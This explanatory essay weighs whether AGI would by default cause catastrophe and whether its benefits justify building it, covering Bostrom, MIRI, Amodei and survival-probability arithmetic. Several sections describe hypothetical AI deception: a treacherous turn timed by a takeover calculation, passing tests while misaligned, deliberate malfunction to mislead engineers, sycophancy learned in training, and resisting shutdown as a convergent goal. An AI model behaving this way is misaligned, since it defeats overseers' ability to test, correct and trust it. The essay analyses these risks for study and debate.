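# Is Doom the Default Outcome of AGI, and Would the Benefits Justify Building It Anyway?

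## The two claims and where they come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Several companies are trying to build AGI, and many of the people who work on it expect superintelligence to follow. Two claims have shaped the argument over whether anyone should build superintelligence. The first is that it would by default destroy humanity. The second is that a superintelligence that did what people wanted would do so much good, above all by helping people live longer and healthier lives, that building it is worth a large risk. The claims answer different questions, and some people hold both.

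### Terms

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, according to TIME, and the computer scientist Shane Legg arrived at it independently in 2002. The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom deliberately left open how anyone would build it, as Burden et al. (2023) note in their history of the subject, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. There is no sharp border between AGI and superintelligence. Current AI already writes text and code far faster than any person, so a system that matched people in every skill would be faster than them from the start.

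An AI is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend, and misaligned if it pursues others. Burden et al. use the word slightly more broadly, for a system that behaves according to the values of some person, some institution or humanity as a whole. An AI that faithfully served a dictator could count as aligned under either definition, so alignment alone does not guarantee that everyone benefits.

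Alignment is difficult partly because developers do not program a modern AI's goals directly. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, they run the system on a task, score its behaviour with a numerical reward, and adjust it so that it scores higher next time. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini of the arguments for catastrophic risk, describes two ways this can go wrong. First, the reward may fail to capture what the designers wanted. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, steered in circles collecting points and never tried to win. Second, the reward may be right, but the system may learn a goal that fits it only during training. Another system learned to gather shields as protection against monsters, and kept gathering them in places that had no monsters. The boat's behaviour was harmless, but the worry is that the same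 kind of failure could occur in a system that its makers cannot outthink. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, compares the makers' position in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) to that of a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never regain control over what happens to them. Bales and colleagues use the broader term "catastrophic risk," which also includes globally devastating harm that need not be permanent.

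These differences matter for P(doom), the half-joking name for a person's probability that AI causes catastrophe. The number means little unless the person specifies the outcome, the period and the condition. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent extinction from AI, quotes two estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field. He gives a 10% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity" within 20 years, and elsewhere puts the risk of "the existential threat" at "more than 50%". He may have changed his mind, or he may equally have been answering different questions, since only the 10% estimate has a deadline and plainly concerns extinction.

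### What each claim asserts

In this debate, calling doom the "default" means that catastrophe is the expected result if anyone builds superintelligence without a solution to alignment that goes well beyond ordinary effort. MIRI holds that if anyone builds it with anything like the field's present understanding and methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

Someone can accept the conditional and still have a low P(doom), because the condition may never come about. Suppose extinction is 90% likely without a solution to alignment and 2% likely with one. If researchers have a 50% chance of finding the solution in time, the launch risk, meaning the probability that everyone dies when developers deploy superintelligence, is 46%. If they have a 95% chance, the launch risk is about 6%. MIRI is alarmed because it also forecasts that the field is not on track to solve alignment before the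 leading companies succeed. A critic of MIRI's conclusion can therefore dispute either the conditional or the forecast.

The claim about benefits is that building superintelligence has a higher expected value than not building it. Expected value is the average value of all the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so even unlikely outcomes count towards it. The claim about doom uses "expected" differently, to describe the most likely outcome.

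A small calculation shows how the two claims combine. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts with a model that counts only the remaining years of people now alive. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. If a launch goes well, medicine might hold everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them roughly 1,400 years. In a much more modest case, they gain 20 years, for a total of 60. If the launch goes badly, they have none. The launch risks in the table are illustrative, and each assumes that alignment is unsolved at launch.

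| Launch risk | Years left if the launch goes well | Expected years if built now | Expected years if never built | Is extinction the likelier result? | Is building worth more than never building? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,400 | 280 | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 60 | 12 | 40 | Yes | No |
| 10% | 1,400 | 1,260 | 40 | No | Yes |
| 40% | 60 | 36 | 40 | No | No |

If launching AGI has an 80% chance of killing everyone and people stand to gain 1,400 years of life from success, both claims are true, because building still yields seven times as many expected years as not building. If the gain were only 20 years, the claim about doom would still be true, but the claim about benefits would be false. The claims can be true or false in any combination, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against the other.

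Neither claim is enough to decide what to do. The claim about doom doesn't cover the alternative to building AGI, and a gamble that will probably kill can still be the better choice for someone who is dying anyway. The claim about benefits compares building now with never building, and leaves out waiting. Suppose that ten years of safety research would halve the 80% risk, and that people meanwhile die at a steady rate that gives them 40 more years on average. Even counting deaths during the wait, they could expect about 660 more years of life, more than twice what an immediate launch offers. If the research left the risk at 80%, they could expect only about 227 years, and waiting would be a mistake. So someone with the same view of the dangers and benefits should launch or wait depending on how much the research would reduce the risk.

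### From the first warnings to the AI companies

Both claims appear in a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that such a machine would be the "last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later writers tended to focus on either the benefit or the danger. Burden et al. recount that the science fiction author Vernor Vinge warned of human extinction in 1993, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil looked forward to 20,000 years' worth of technological progress in a single century.

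Eliezer Yudkowsky, now among the best-known pessimists about AGI, was at first hopeful about it. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, which renamed itself MIRI in 2013, says its original goal was "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such an AI with human values would be a separate problem, and the institute shifted most of its research to it. He still thought then that people could control a superintelligence if they made it "Friendly", his word for an AI that is on the whole benevolent. By 2020 the institute's leaders doubted that their own research, or anyone else's, would produce results in time. MIRI now wants AI development to stop altogether until somebody has solved alignment.

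An exchange from 2008 shows where the two sides disagreed. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how Yudkowsky realized he was not ready to build an AI. Legg objected in the comments that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. He also argued that a group without a concrete design would miss important things. Yudkowsky answered that AGI researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even the basic problems he had already worked out, problems that "look like automatic killers to me". Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that building AGI sooner was pointless unless the plan led to a good outcome.

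Two years later Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Their mission was to develop AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems. Legg routinely told job applicants about the risks. TIME reports that these conversations left Lila Ibrahim, later the company's chief operating officer, worried about her children's future, but she took the job.

The wording of the question comes from "Is the default outcome doom?", a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, summarised the chapter as arguing that the default is likely to be catastrophic, so designers must take great care over a superintelligence's final goals. Brundage wrote that Bostrom also described the potential upside eloquently, and the book did not call for abandoning the technology. Bostrom listed both extinction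 and "extremely good outcomes" as having a significant chance of occurring. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book, and Musk gave $10 million to research on keeping AI safe.

Some of its admirers then started AI companies. Early in 2015 Sam Altman, then a start-up investor, wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic. That May he emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, to develop it first. The *OpenAI Email Archives* reproduce the email from the later court case between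 the two men. By the end of 2015 Altman, Musk and others had founded OpenAI.

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, explained themselves in related terms in 2023. They expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, but wrote that "we aren't confident it will go well". Their main reason for building powerful models was that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and nobody could study those dangers without such systems. This was close to Legg's second objection from 2008. The founders conceded that such safety research might speed up the arrival of dangerous AI.

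Altman's email assumes that somebody will build the technology whatever anyone else decides, a premise that belongs to neither of the two claims. If so, choosing not to build it would not lead to a world without superintelligence, and the 40 years in the table are the wrong comparison. But people who act on the premise help to make it true. Musk has come to make a similar point. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's dominance, and The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI's founding, and Anthropic's later split from it, sped up the race he had hoped to slow. Musk is hardly a neutral witness, since he runs a competitor and has fought OpenAI in court, but his account also reflects badly on his own role.

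### Four positions and five questions

Four positions have grown out of this history. MIRI argues that development must stop until someone solves alignment. Sceptics such as the philosopher David Thorstad think the danger is overstated. Bostrom argues in his 2026 paper that even a high risk is often worth accepting for the sake of people now alive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to build, but carefully. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he describes a "middle way" between forgoing AI and rushing it, and calls for slower gains in capability.

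The four positions differ in more than optimism. Bostrom says his conclusion holds even under very pessimistic assumptions about misaligned AI, so he and MIRI could agree on a fairly high launch risk and still give opposite advice. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, groups Bostrom and Amodei as advocates of "AI accelerationism", a position he finds abhorrent. Both want superintelligence built, but they reason differently about the risk. Bostrom treats the launch risk as a quantity that falls as safety research advances, and asks when it has fallen far enough. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, that it is a mistake to picture AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the choices of builders and governments determine the size of the risk.

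The disagreements come down to five questions:

1. How likely is catastrophe? Estimates run from near certainty to too small to deserve special concern, and Bales and colleagues find little consensus.
2. How large are the benefits? At a launch risk of 80%, the difference between 60 and 1,400 years of life was enough to reverse the verdict on building.
3. Does waiting make AI safer, and how quickly? Delay costs the lives of people who die in the meantime, and pays only if the launch risk falls fast enough to make up for them.
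4. Whose lives count? Bostrom's figures cover people now alive, and a calculation that included all possible future generations would put far more weight on avoiding extinction.
5. Who may decide? A gamble with a good average is still a gamble with other people's lives, and most of them have never been asked.

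## The case that catastrophe is the default and development must stop

The best-known argument for expecting catastrophe comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. John Danaher, a legal scholar, divided it into numbered steps on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, and the list below closely follows his version. In this argument, a final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake.

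1. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage, meaning enough of a lead over every other intelligence, human or artificial, to shape the whole future of life that began on Earth.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence need not be benevolent. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Almost any final goal gives a system reasons to pursue the same few intermediate goals, including gathering resources without limit. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.
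4. People consist of useful matter, and they depend on a great deal more of it to stay alive.
5. The first superintelligence could therefore have both the power and a reason to do things that would make humanity extinct.

Bostrom concluded that the outcome "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct". The philosopher Gregor Betz, who mapped the book's reasoning in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), describes the default outcome in its central thesis as "plausible". Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat all arguments of this kind as support for a plausible conclusion, not a proven or very probable one.

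### What each premise contributes

Without a decisive advantage, a superintelligence with bad goals would be one power among several. It might do terrible damage, but others could bargain with it or stop it. The premise that it would have such an advantage also supports the claim about resources. In *The Superintelligent Will*, which sets out the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, Bostrom (2012) argues that a superintelligence with no serious rivals would expand without limit. He concedes that expansion may not be worthwhile for systems that compete with others of similar power.

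Bales and colleagues describe two other routes to the same position that don't require a single winner. Software is easy to copy, so a large population of capable systems could prevail by numbers if they cooperated. People might also hand over power willingly, for instance by giving AI control of military drones. On either route, the argument requires only that misaligned systems end up with more power than people can take back.

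According to the orthogonality thesis, a system intelligent enough to be dangerous need not have good goals. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a system can apply that skill to any end, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, and planning ability makes a system powerful.

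The orthogonality thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, but Bostrom argues that it does not depend on Hume. Even if some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a system might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them, or it might have another desire strong enough to override that motivation. The exceptions Bostrom allows are minor. A very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

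The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. Bostrom says deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that valued human welfare, although one that cared only about calculating the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build. The thesis is therefore a reason not to assume that a superintelligence would be benevolent just because it is intelligent, but we can't use it to estimate which minds people will build or how probable disaster is.

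Instrumental convergence explains why a system with a strange goal would come into conflict with people. Without it, a superintelligence whose goal was to count grains of sand might leave everyone alone. Bostrom lists five things that would help with almost any goal: survival, unchanged final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A system that calculates pi will calculate more digits if it has more computers and nobody switches it off or rewrites its goal.

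The argument may also apply to systems with modest goals. Suppose a system's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the system has no reason to stop if using the resources has no downside for it and it has no better use for them. The example depends on both of those conditions, and on the system maximising its chance of success instead of settling for good enough.

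The argument does not depend on AI being malicious, because its premise is that people need resources a superintelligence would take. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Rejecting this premise would mean believing that a superintelligence could take everything it had a use for and still leave people enough to live on.

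### Good behaviour while weak

Bostrom argues that testing a system before release would not reliably show whether it is friendly, because behaving well under test is useful for almost any goal. If developers kept the system in a sealed simulation and released it only after it behaved well in many realistic situations, an unfriendly system that needed people to let it out would behave as well as a friendly one.

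*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a book excerpt, describes a hypothetical in which a careful society fails to see the danger. Driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians. Engineers make the systems smarter, and accidents become rarer. After years of this, everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer AI, and the data support them. Then a laboratory tests a far more general system, gets excellent results and releases it. But the lesson held only for weak systems. In what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, then begins without warning to remake the world according to its own goals once it is strong enough.

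An AI system could switch abruptly from cooperating to attempting a takeover. Suppose its goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible. It would get 10 units of computing if it always cooperated, 1,000 if it seized the world's computers, and none if it tried and failed. Once its chance of success passed 1%, trying would yield more computing on average than cooperating. A patient system would wait longer if its chances were still improving. Until it tried, it could behave exactly like a system devoted to its users.

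An AI can also behave well in tests and become dangerous later without ever hiding anything. In another of Bostrom's examples, developers give an AI the final goal of making the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and charming, and it gets better at this as it becomes more capable. Eventually it is capable enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. Even a perfect lie detector would have cleared the AI during the tests, because it had not yet formed the dangerous plan.

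In a third version, the AI does not need to survive. It might deliberately malfunction in an interesting and reassuring way, expecting engineers to shut it down, draw the wrong lesson and place more trust in a successor with similar goals.

### Whether good behaviour counts for anything

If an unfriendly superintelligence would pass every test, it is hard to see what evidence could show that a system was safe. Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom's argument to one in the philosophy of religion. Some theists respond to the problem of evil by saying that people cannot conclude that suffering is pointless just because it seems so, since God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Critics answer that someone who believed this could not tell whether to rescue a dying child, since the child's death might serve some hidden good. Like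 these theists, Bostrom appeals to a mind that people cannot follow, in his case to argue that they cannot conclude that an AI is safe just because it seems so.

Danaher thinks the consequences may be similar. A system could conceal its intelligence as well as its aims, so for all anyone knew, a dangerous one might already exist. Danaher's paper used Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson as examples, though suspecting either seemed odd in the mid-2010s. Danaher does not choose between two possible conclusions. One is that the idea of a treacherous turn is absurd, and resembles Hume's correct but rightly ignored point that no number of past sunrises proves there will be another. The other is that Bostrom was not worried enough, and that people should shut down AI research and hope that no system is already dangerous.

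Danaher does give one reason to favour the more alarming conclusion. If God made everything, then everything anyone observes is some evidence of God's intentions, but observing an AI in an artificial test environment gives far less evidence of the AI's intentions. A system's short-term benefits don't settle the matter either, since a patient, unfriendly system would provide them too.

The best reply, I would have thought obvious to a gambler, is that evidence comes in degrees.

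Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a system is misaligned, and an aligned system would pass every test. If a misaligned system would also pass every test, the odds stay even however many tests the developer runs. But if a misaligned system has an independent 10% chance of failing each test, it has only a 12% chance of passing twenty. After twenty passes, the developer should put the chance of misalignment at about 11%. Good behaviour is therefore evidence of alignment unless a misaligned system would deceive perfectly. Real tests provide weaker evidence than in this example, because a system that can recognise one test can probably recognise others like it.

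Bostrom's own book leaves some room for this reply. Danaher reports that it allows for a brief moment after a system first thinks of deceiving people and before it has learned to hide the thought, when developers inspecting its internal workings might catch it. Bostrom expects a sufficiently capable system to disguise its thinking too, but it may be very hard to make a thought look innocent and still use it to plan. Tests of current models now provide some evidence on how far developers can rely on such inspection. Inspection would not help with the sponsor's AI, whose dangerous plan appears only after the tests are over.

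The possibility of a treacherous turn makes good behavior in tests less reassuring, but it does not show that any system has bad goals. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that a system had bad goals, and then ran tests that could not tell good goals from bad, should still think the chance is 1%. To expect extinction, pessimists need a separate reason to think that the goals will be wrong.

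### The argument from training

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that catastrophe is the default outcome of building superintelligence and that development must stop. MIRI makes much the same case in *The Problem*, in five claims: AI will not stop at human ability; superintelligence is very likely to be goal-oriented; it is very likely to pursue the wrong goals; building it with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous; and a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. The third claim is a forecast, so it goes further than Bostrom's premise that a superintelligence could have almost any goal.

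To support its claim about human ability, MIRI points to the board game Go. Within about a year, AI went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days, without studying any human games. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can add computing power far more easily than evolution could enlarge a skull that has to fit through the birth canal. Go has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, so it is weaker evidence about how quickly AI would surpass people at politics or experimental science.

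An AI system "wants" something, in the sense this argument needs, if it reliably steers towards it and finds new routes when the old ones are blocked. It does not have to be conscious or have feelings. Bales and colleagues report that the main reason to expect AI to have goals is that pursuing them is a good way to complete complicated tasks, so training a system on such tasks may produce goals even if nobody puts them there.

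The book's central point is that developers grow modern AI rather than design it. A model is an enormous collection of numbers, which developers adjust by gradient descent. They calculate how a small change to each number would have affected the model's score, then nudge the numbers in the direction that improves it. The resulting system scores well, but the developers cannot easily tell from the numbers what goals it has.

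*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the book's website, gives flattery as an example of the result. Developers want chatbots to help people and improve their lives, but in training they often reinforced models for flattering users. Some models became so sycophantic that they fed users' delusions.

A made-up example shows how training can produce the wrong goal. Imagine 100 training conversations, scored by how pleased the user is. In 90 of them, honest help pleases the user. In the other 10, the truth is unwelcome. A model that tries to help scores 90 and a model that tries to please scores 100, so training favours the one that tries to please. Now suppose the developers notice and rescore those 10 conversations to reward honesty. A model that tries to help now scores 100, but so does a model that tries to say whatever its graders will approve of. Because their scores are equal, which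 one training produces depends on which was easier for gradient descent to reach. The two would behave differently only when the model could win approval in a way its graders had never considered, as the sponsor's AI did with its electrodes.

The first half of the example is a mistake in the scoring, which developers can fix once they see it. The second half is more worrying, because the goal is wrong even though the scoring is perfect. But an example like this shows only that training can produce an unintended goal, not that the goal would usually be far enough from the intended one to be fatal.

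Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution as an analogy for AI training. Natural selection shaped people by a single standard, the spread of their genes, yet people use contraception. In an answer on the book's website about why an AI's goals might differ from its training target, they argue that many people are not simply enthusiastic about spreading their genes, even when they would have to give up little to do it. Part of their evidence comes from Yudkowsky's Twitter followers, who they admit are not a representative sample. One critic replies in *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* that training is closer to breeding dogs, since developers choose the environment as well as the standard.

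They also argue that giving an AI nearly the right values would not be good enough. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, they write that training on human writing may give an AI some drives loosely connected to human concepts, but that "caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target". In a passage of the book that Huntington (2026) quotes in a review for the journal *Family Medicine*, they say that a machine might be able to feel joy and wonder, but only if someone carefully crafted it to.

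This argument rests on how many possible goals differ from the intended ones. It is strong if training selects among possible goals more or less at random, and much weaker if training tends to produce the intended ones. Most of the later dispute about the book is over which of these is true.

### Why the first failure would be the last

Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence cannot become safe the way many technologies did after a bad start, because nobody would be left to learn from the failure. Suppose each attempt at something new has a 30% chance of working. Engineers who can make ten attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success, even if they learn nothing along the way, but their chance is only 30% if the first failure kills everyone.

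*Why would making humans smarter help?* points out that alchemists were sure for centuries that they were close to turning lead into gold, and the world survived their mistakes. It argues that humanity would not survive similar mistakes with superintelligence. A low opinion of researchers' judgement is central to the argument, which holds that people are not at a level where believing they have solved alignment is much evidence that they have.

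A natural objection is that developers get practice on weaker systems, so launching a superintelligence would not really be a first attempt. Pessimists reply, drawing on the treacherous turn, that every system developers have practised on was too weak to take over, while a superintelligence will not be. If methods that work on the weaker systems carry over, the 30% in the example is far too low, but if they do not, the practice prepares developers less than it seems to.

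Yudkowsky and Soares also do not expect AI to solve the alignment problem for its makers. They argue in the same piece that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be intelligent enough to be dangerous. Developers also could not train it specifically to produce good alignment research, they say, because they have no reliable way to grade its answers.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not demand certainty that AI will be safe. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* says that a proof of good behaviour is probably impossible even in principle, and gives the example of a flaw in computer memory. According to the circuit diagram, a program that never writes to a memory cell cannot change it, but attackers found that they could do so by rapidly switching the cells on either side. The proof was sound for the mathematical transistors, but real ones behaved differently.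 Yudkowsky and Soares object to a much larger danger than a small remaining risk, and compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff rather than one with faulty seatbelts.

These further claims turn a warning into a demand to stop, which Bostrom's premises alone had not done. In Betz's reading of the 2014 book, those premises lead instead to the recommendation to learn how to shape a superintelligence's values, since attempts to confine it would be unreliable. The book also contains an argument for starting early, on the grounds that society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way, and that an effort that begins sooner will take longer to succeed, which leaves more time to prepare. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the companies are nowhere near a solution and would get no second chance, so they want a worldwide ban enforced by treaty.

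### Three meanings of "default"

Writers who call catastrophe the default can mean quite different things.

| What "default" means | What would avert catastrophe | Who means it |
|---|---|---|
| Without special effort | Enough care over the system's goals before launch | Bostrom, in 2014 |
| With today's methods | A far deeper understanding of alignment, which may take decades | MIRI; Yudkowsky and Soares |
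| Almost whatever anyone does | Only never building it | None of these authors, although the book's title suggests it |

A very careful developer could accept everything in Bostrom's 2014 book and carry on.

MIRI's condition is harder to avoid, because even an unusually careful company would fail if it used the field's present methods. Yudkowsky and Soares use "default" in the same way. In their answer about provable safety, they write that people will "predictably all die" if they rush ahead at the present level of knowledge.

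They say that alignment does not look fundamentally unsolvable, so their position allows exceptions that their title, read literally, does not. This makes little practical difference if superintelligence arrives within a few years, because they doubt that any effort could produce the missing knowledge by then. A company that promises to take special care has therefore answered Bostrom's 2014 warning but not theirs. To answer theirs, it would have to show that its methods work on systems stronger than any it can safely test.

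### What they say about the benefits

One can make this case without disputing how good an aligned superintelligence would be. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it would be "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds". They see the choice as one between rushing, which kills everyone, and taking the time to do the job properly, rather than between now and never.

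They are less definite about how long that would take. They currently think the most promising plan is to use biotechnology to make some people smarter than Einstein, then give those people ["years or decades"](#) to work on alignment.

They admit that this is very uncertain to work, and that a team of enhanced researchers might be tempted to seize power. They also insist that it cannot be done during the current AI race, so the AI companies would have to shut down first. Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, "after some presumably very long delay", even though the treaty they propose has no end date.

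In the simple model of life expectancy from Bostrom's 2026 paper, people now alive have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. Under this model, someone can grant that superintelligence would bring enormous benefits and still want to wait, for example if the launch risk were 99% today and 30 years of work would cut it to 50%, with people dying at a steady rate in the meantime.

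| Years of life after a successful launch | Expected years if launched now | Expected years if launched after 30 years | Expected years if never launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.6 | 35 | 40 |
| 1,400 | 14 | 352 | 40 |
| 14,000 | 140 | 3,328 | 40 |

Larger benefits raise the value of launching now, but they raise the value of waiting by far more. With a 1% chance of success, launching now would almost certainly fail to deliver the benefits, however large they are, so the best way to gain more is to improve that chance. The size of the benefits does determine whether to build superintelligence at all. Never launching is best in the row with only 60 years of life, while the cautious launch is best in the other two.

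The result depends on both the risk of launching now and the risk that remains after 30 years of work. If that work left the risk at 99%, a delayed launch would give people about 28 expected years in the middle row, fewer than the 40 they would have if nobody ever launched. In Bostrom's model, never launching is also best when the initial risk is extremely high and safety research achieves almost nothing. With 1,400 years at stake, launching now beats never launching if the initial risk is below about 97%. At 90%, launching now gives 140 expected years, and at 99% it gives only 14, so two people who both call the risk "very high" can disagree about whether an immediate launch is better than none.

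Averages also don't show who would be hurt most by waiting. Someone with five years to live will almost certainly not survive a 30-year delay. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would kill the patients that building it quickly is supposed to save, and that those patients have better options. Ordinary medical research can continue, with help from narrow AI that poses no such danger, and patients can have their brains preserved in the hope that later medicine will revive them.

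On the model's numbers, the reply depends on those alternatives. For a patient with five years left, a 1% chance of 1,400 more years is worth 14 expected years, so gambling on an immediate launch would beat waiting to die. But the alternatives do not have to be very good. If brain preservation gave the patient even a 1% chance of the same long life, that chance plus the five remaining years would be worth 19 expected years. Nobody has revived a preserved brain, so the true chance could be lower. The comparison also counts only the patient's years, while an immediate launch would have a 99% chance of killing everyone else as well.

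## The case that catastrophe is not the default

The case for catastrophe rests on two premises: AI will become powerful enough to destroy humanity, and an AI that powerful would do it. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject at least one of them. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity might survive:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough.
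- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research first.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: extremely powerful AI exists and some of it would destroy humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

Either plateau would keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, and alignment or oversight would keep a powerful AI from doing so. Alignment here means less than it usually does, because the AI doesn't have to serve anyone. It could spend its time on obscure mathematics or leave for space.

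### The arithmetic of survival

Cappelen and colleagues treat doom as the outcome only if all four stories fail. They calculate P(doom) by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of those chances is 50%, P(doom) is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. Their definition of "doom" covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's power to make meaningful choices, at any time in the next few thousand years.

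The table gives their five examples. The last column is an addition, and multiplies only the failures of alignment and oversight.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) | P(doom) if AI becomes extremely powerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
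| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 81% |

The claim that doom is the default is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, so the last column is more relevant to it. The cultural plateau fan thinks humanity will probably survive, but mainly because people may ban the technology in time. If they don't, this person expects catastrophe as firmly as many pessimists do.

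Modest disagreements about each story compound into a very large disagreement about the probability of destruction. The strong optimist gives each story nine times the pessimist's chance, which makes the probability of destruction 6,561 times lower. The paper mistakenly applies that ratio to the chance of survival, which rises only from 34% to 99.99%. Someone who gives every story a chance between 5% and 25% should have a P(doom) between 32% and 81%, although the paper prints the lower figure as 24%.

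Cappelen and colleagues conclude that a P(doom) of at least 5% is hard to avoid. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight must save it in at least 75% of the remaining cases to keep P(doom) at or below 5%. But the conclusion depends on how many stories there are. A fifth story with a 50% chance of saving humanity would cut the moderate optimist's P(doom) to 3.1%. That optimist's estimate could also be too low, because oversight has to work against AI that is already powerful and misaligned. If its chance of success is then 20% rather than 50%, the moderate optimist's P(doom) rises to 10%. The arithmetic can't settle how many stories there are or how likely each is to succeed, but it shows which story a sceptic is relying on.

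Few sceptics rely on the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might lead to one. If so, a safety measure that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030 may also remove the warning that would have stopped people from building something far worse by 2040.

### A technology that spreads slowly

It would take remarkable luck for AI technology to plateau for thousands of years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the weaker claim that AI will change society gradually. They compare it to electricity, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They argue that AI does good or harm mainly when people use it, and that institutions are slow to adopt what they cannot check.

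Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence includes about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting outcomes such as crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. One newer tool, for predicting sepsis, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They also point out that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

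The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster progress, answer them point by point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Hospitals may be slow to buy software, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. More importantly, AI companies can use their own models immediately. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that AI was producing much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeding up work on its next models. Slow adoption by hospitals would not prevent an intelligence explosion inside an AI company, though it might limit how much of the world an AI could control at first. The AI Futures Project concedes that factories and robots present more obstacles than software.

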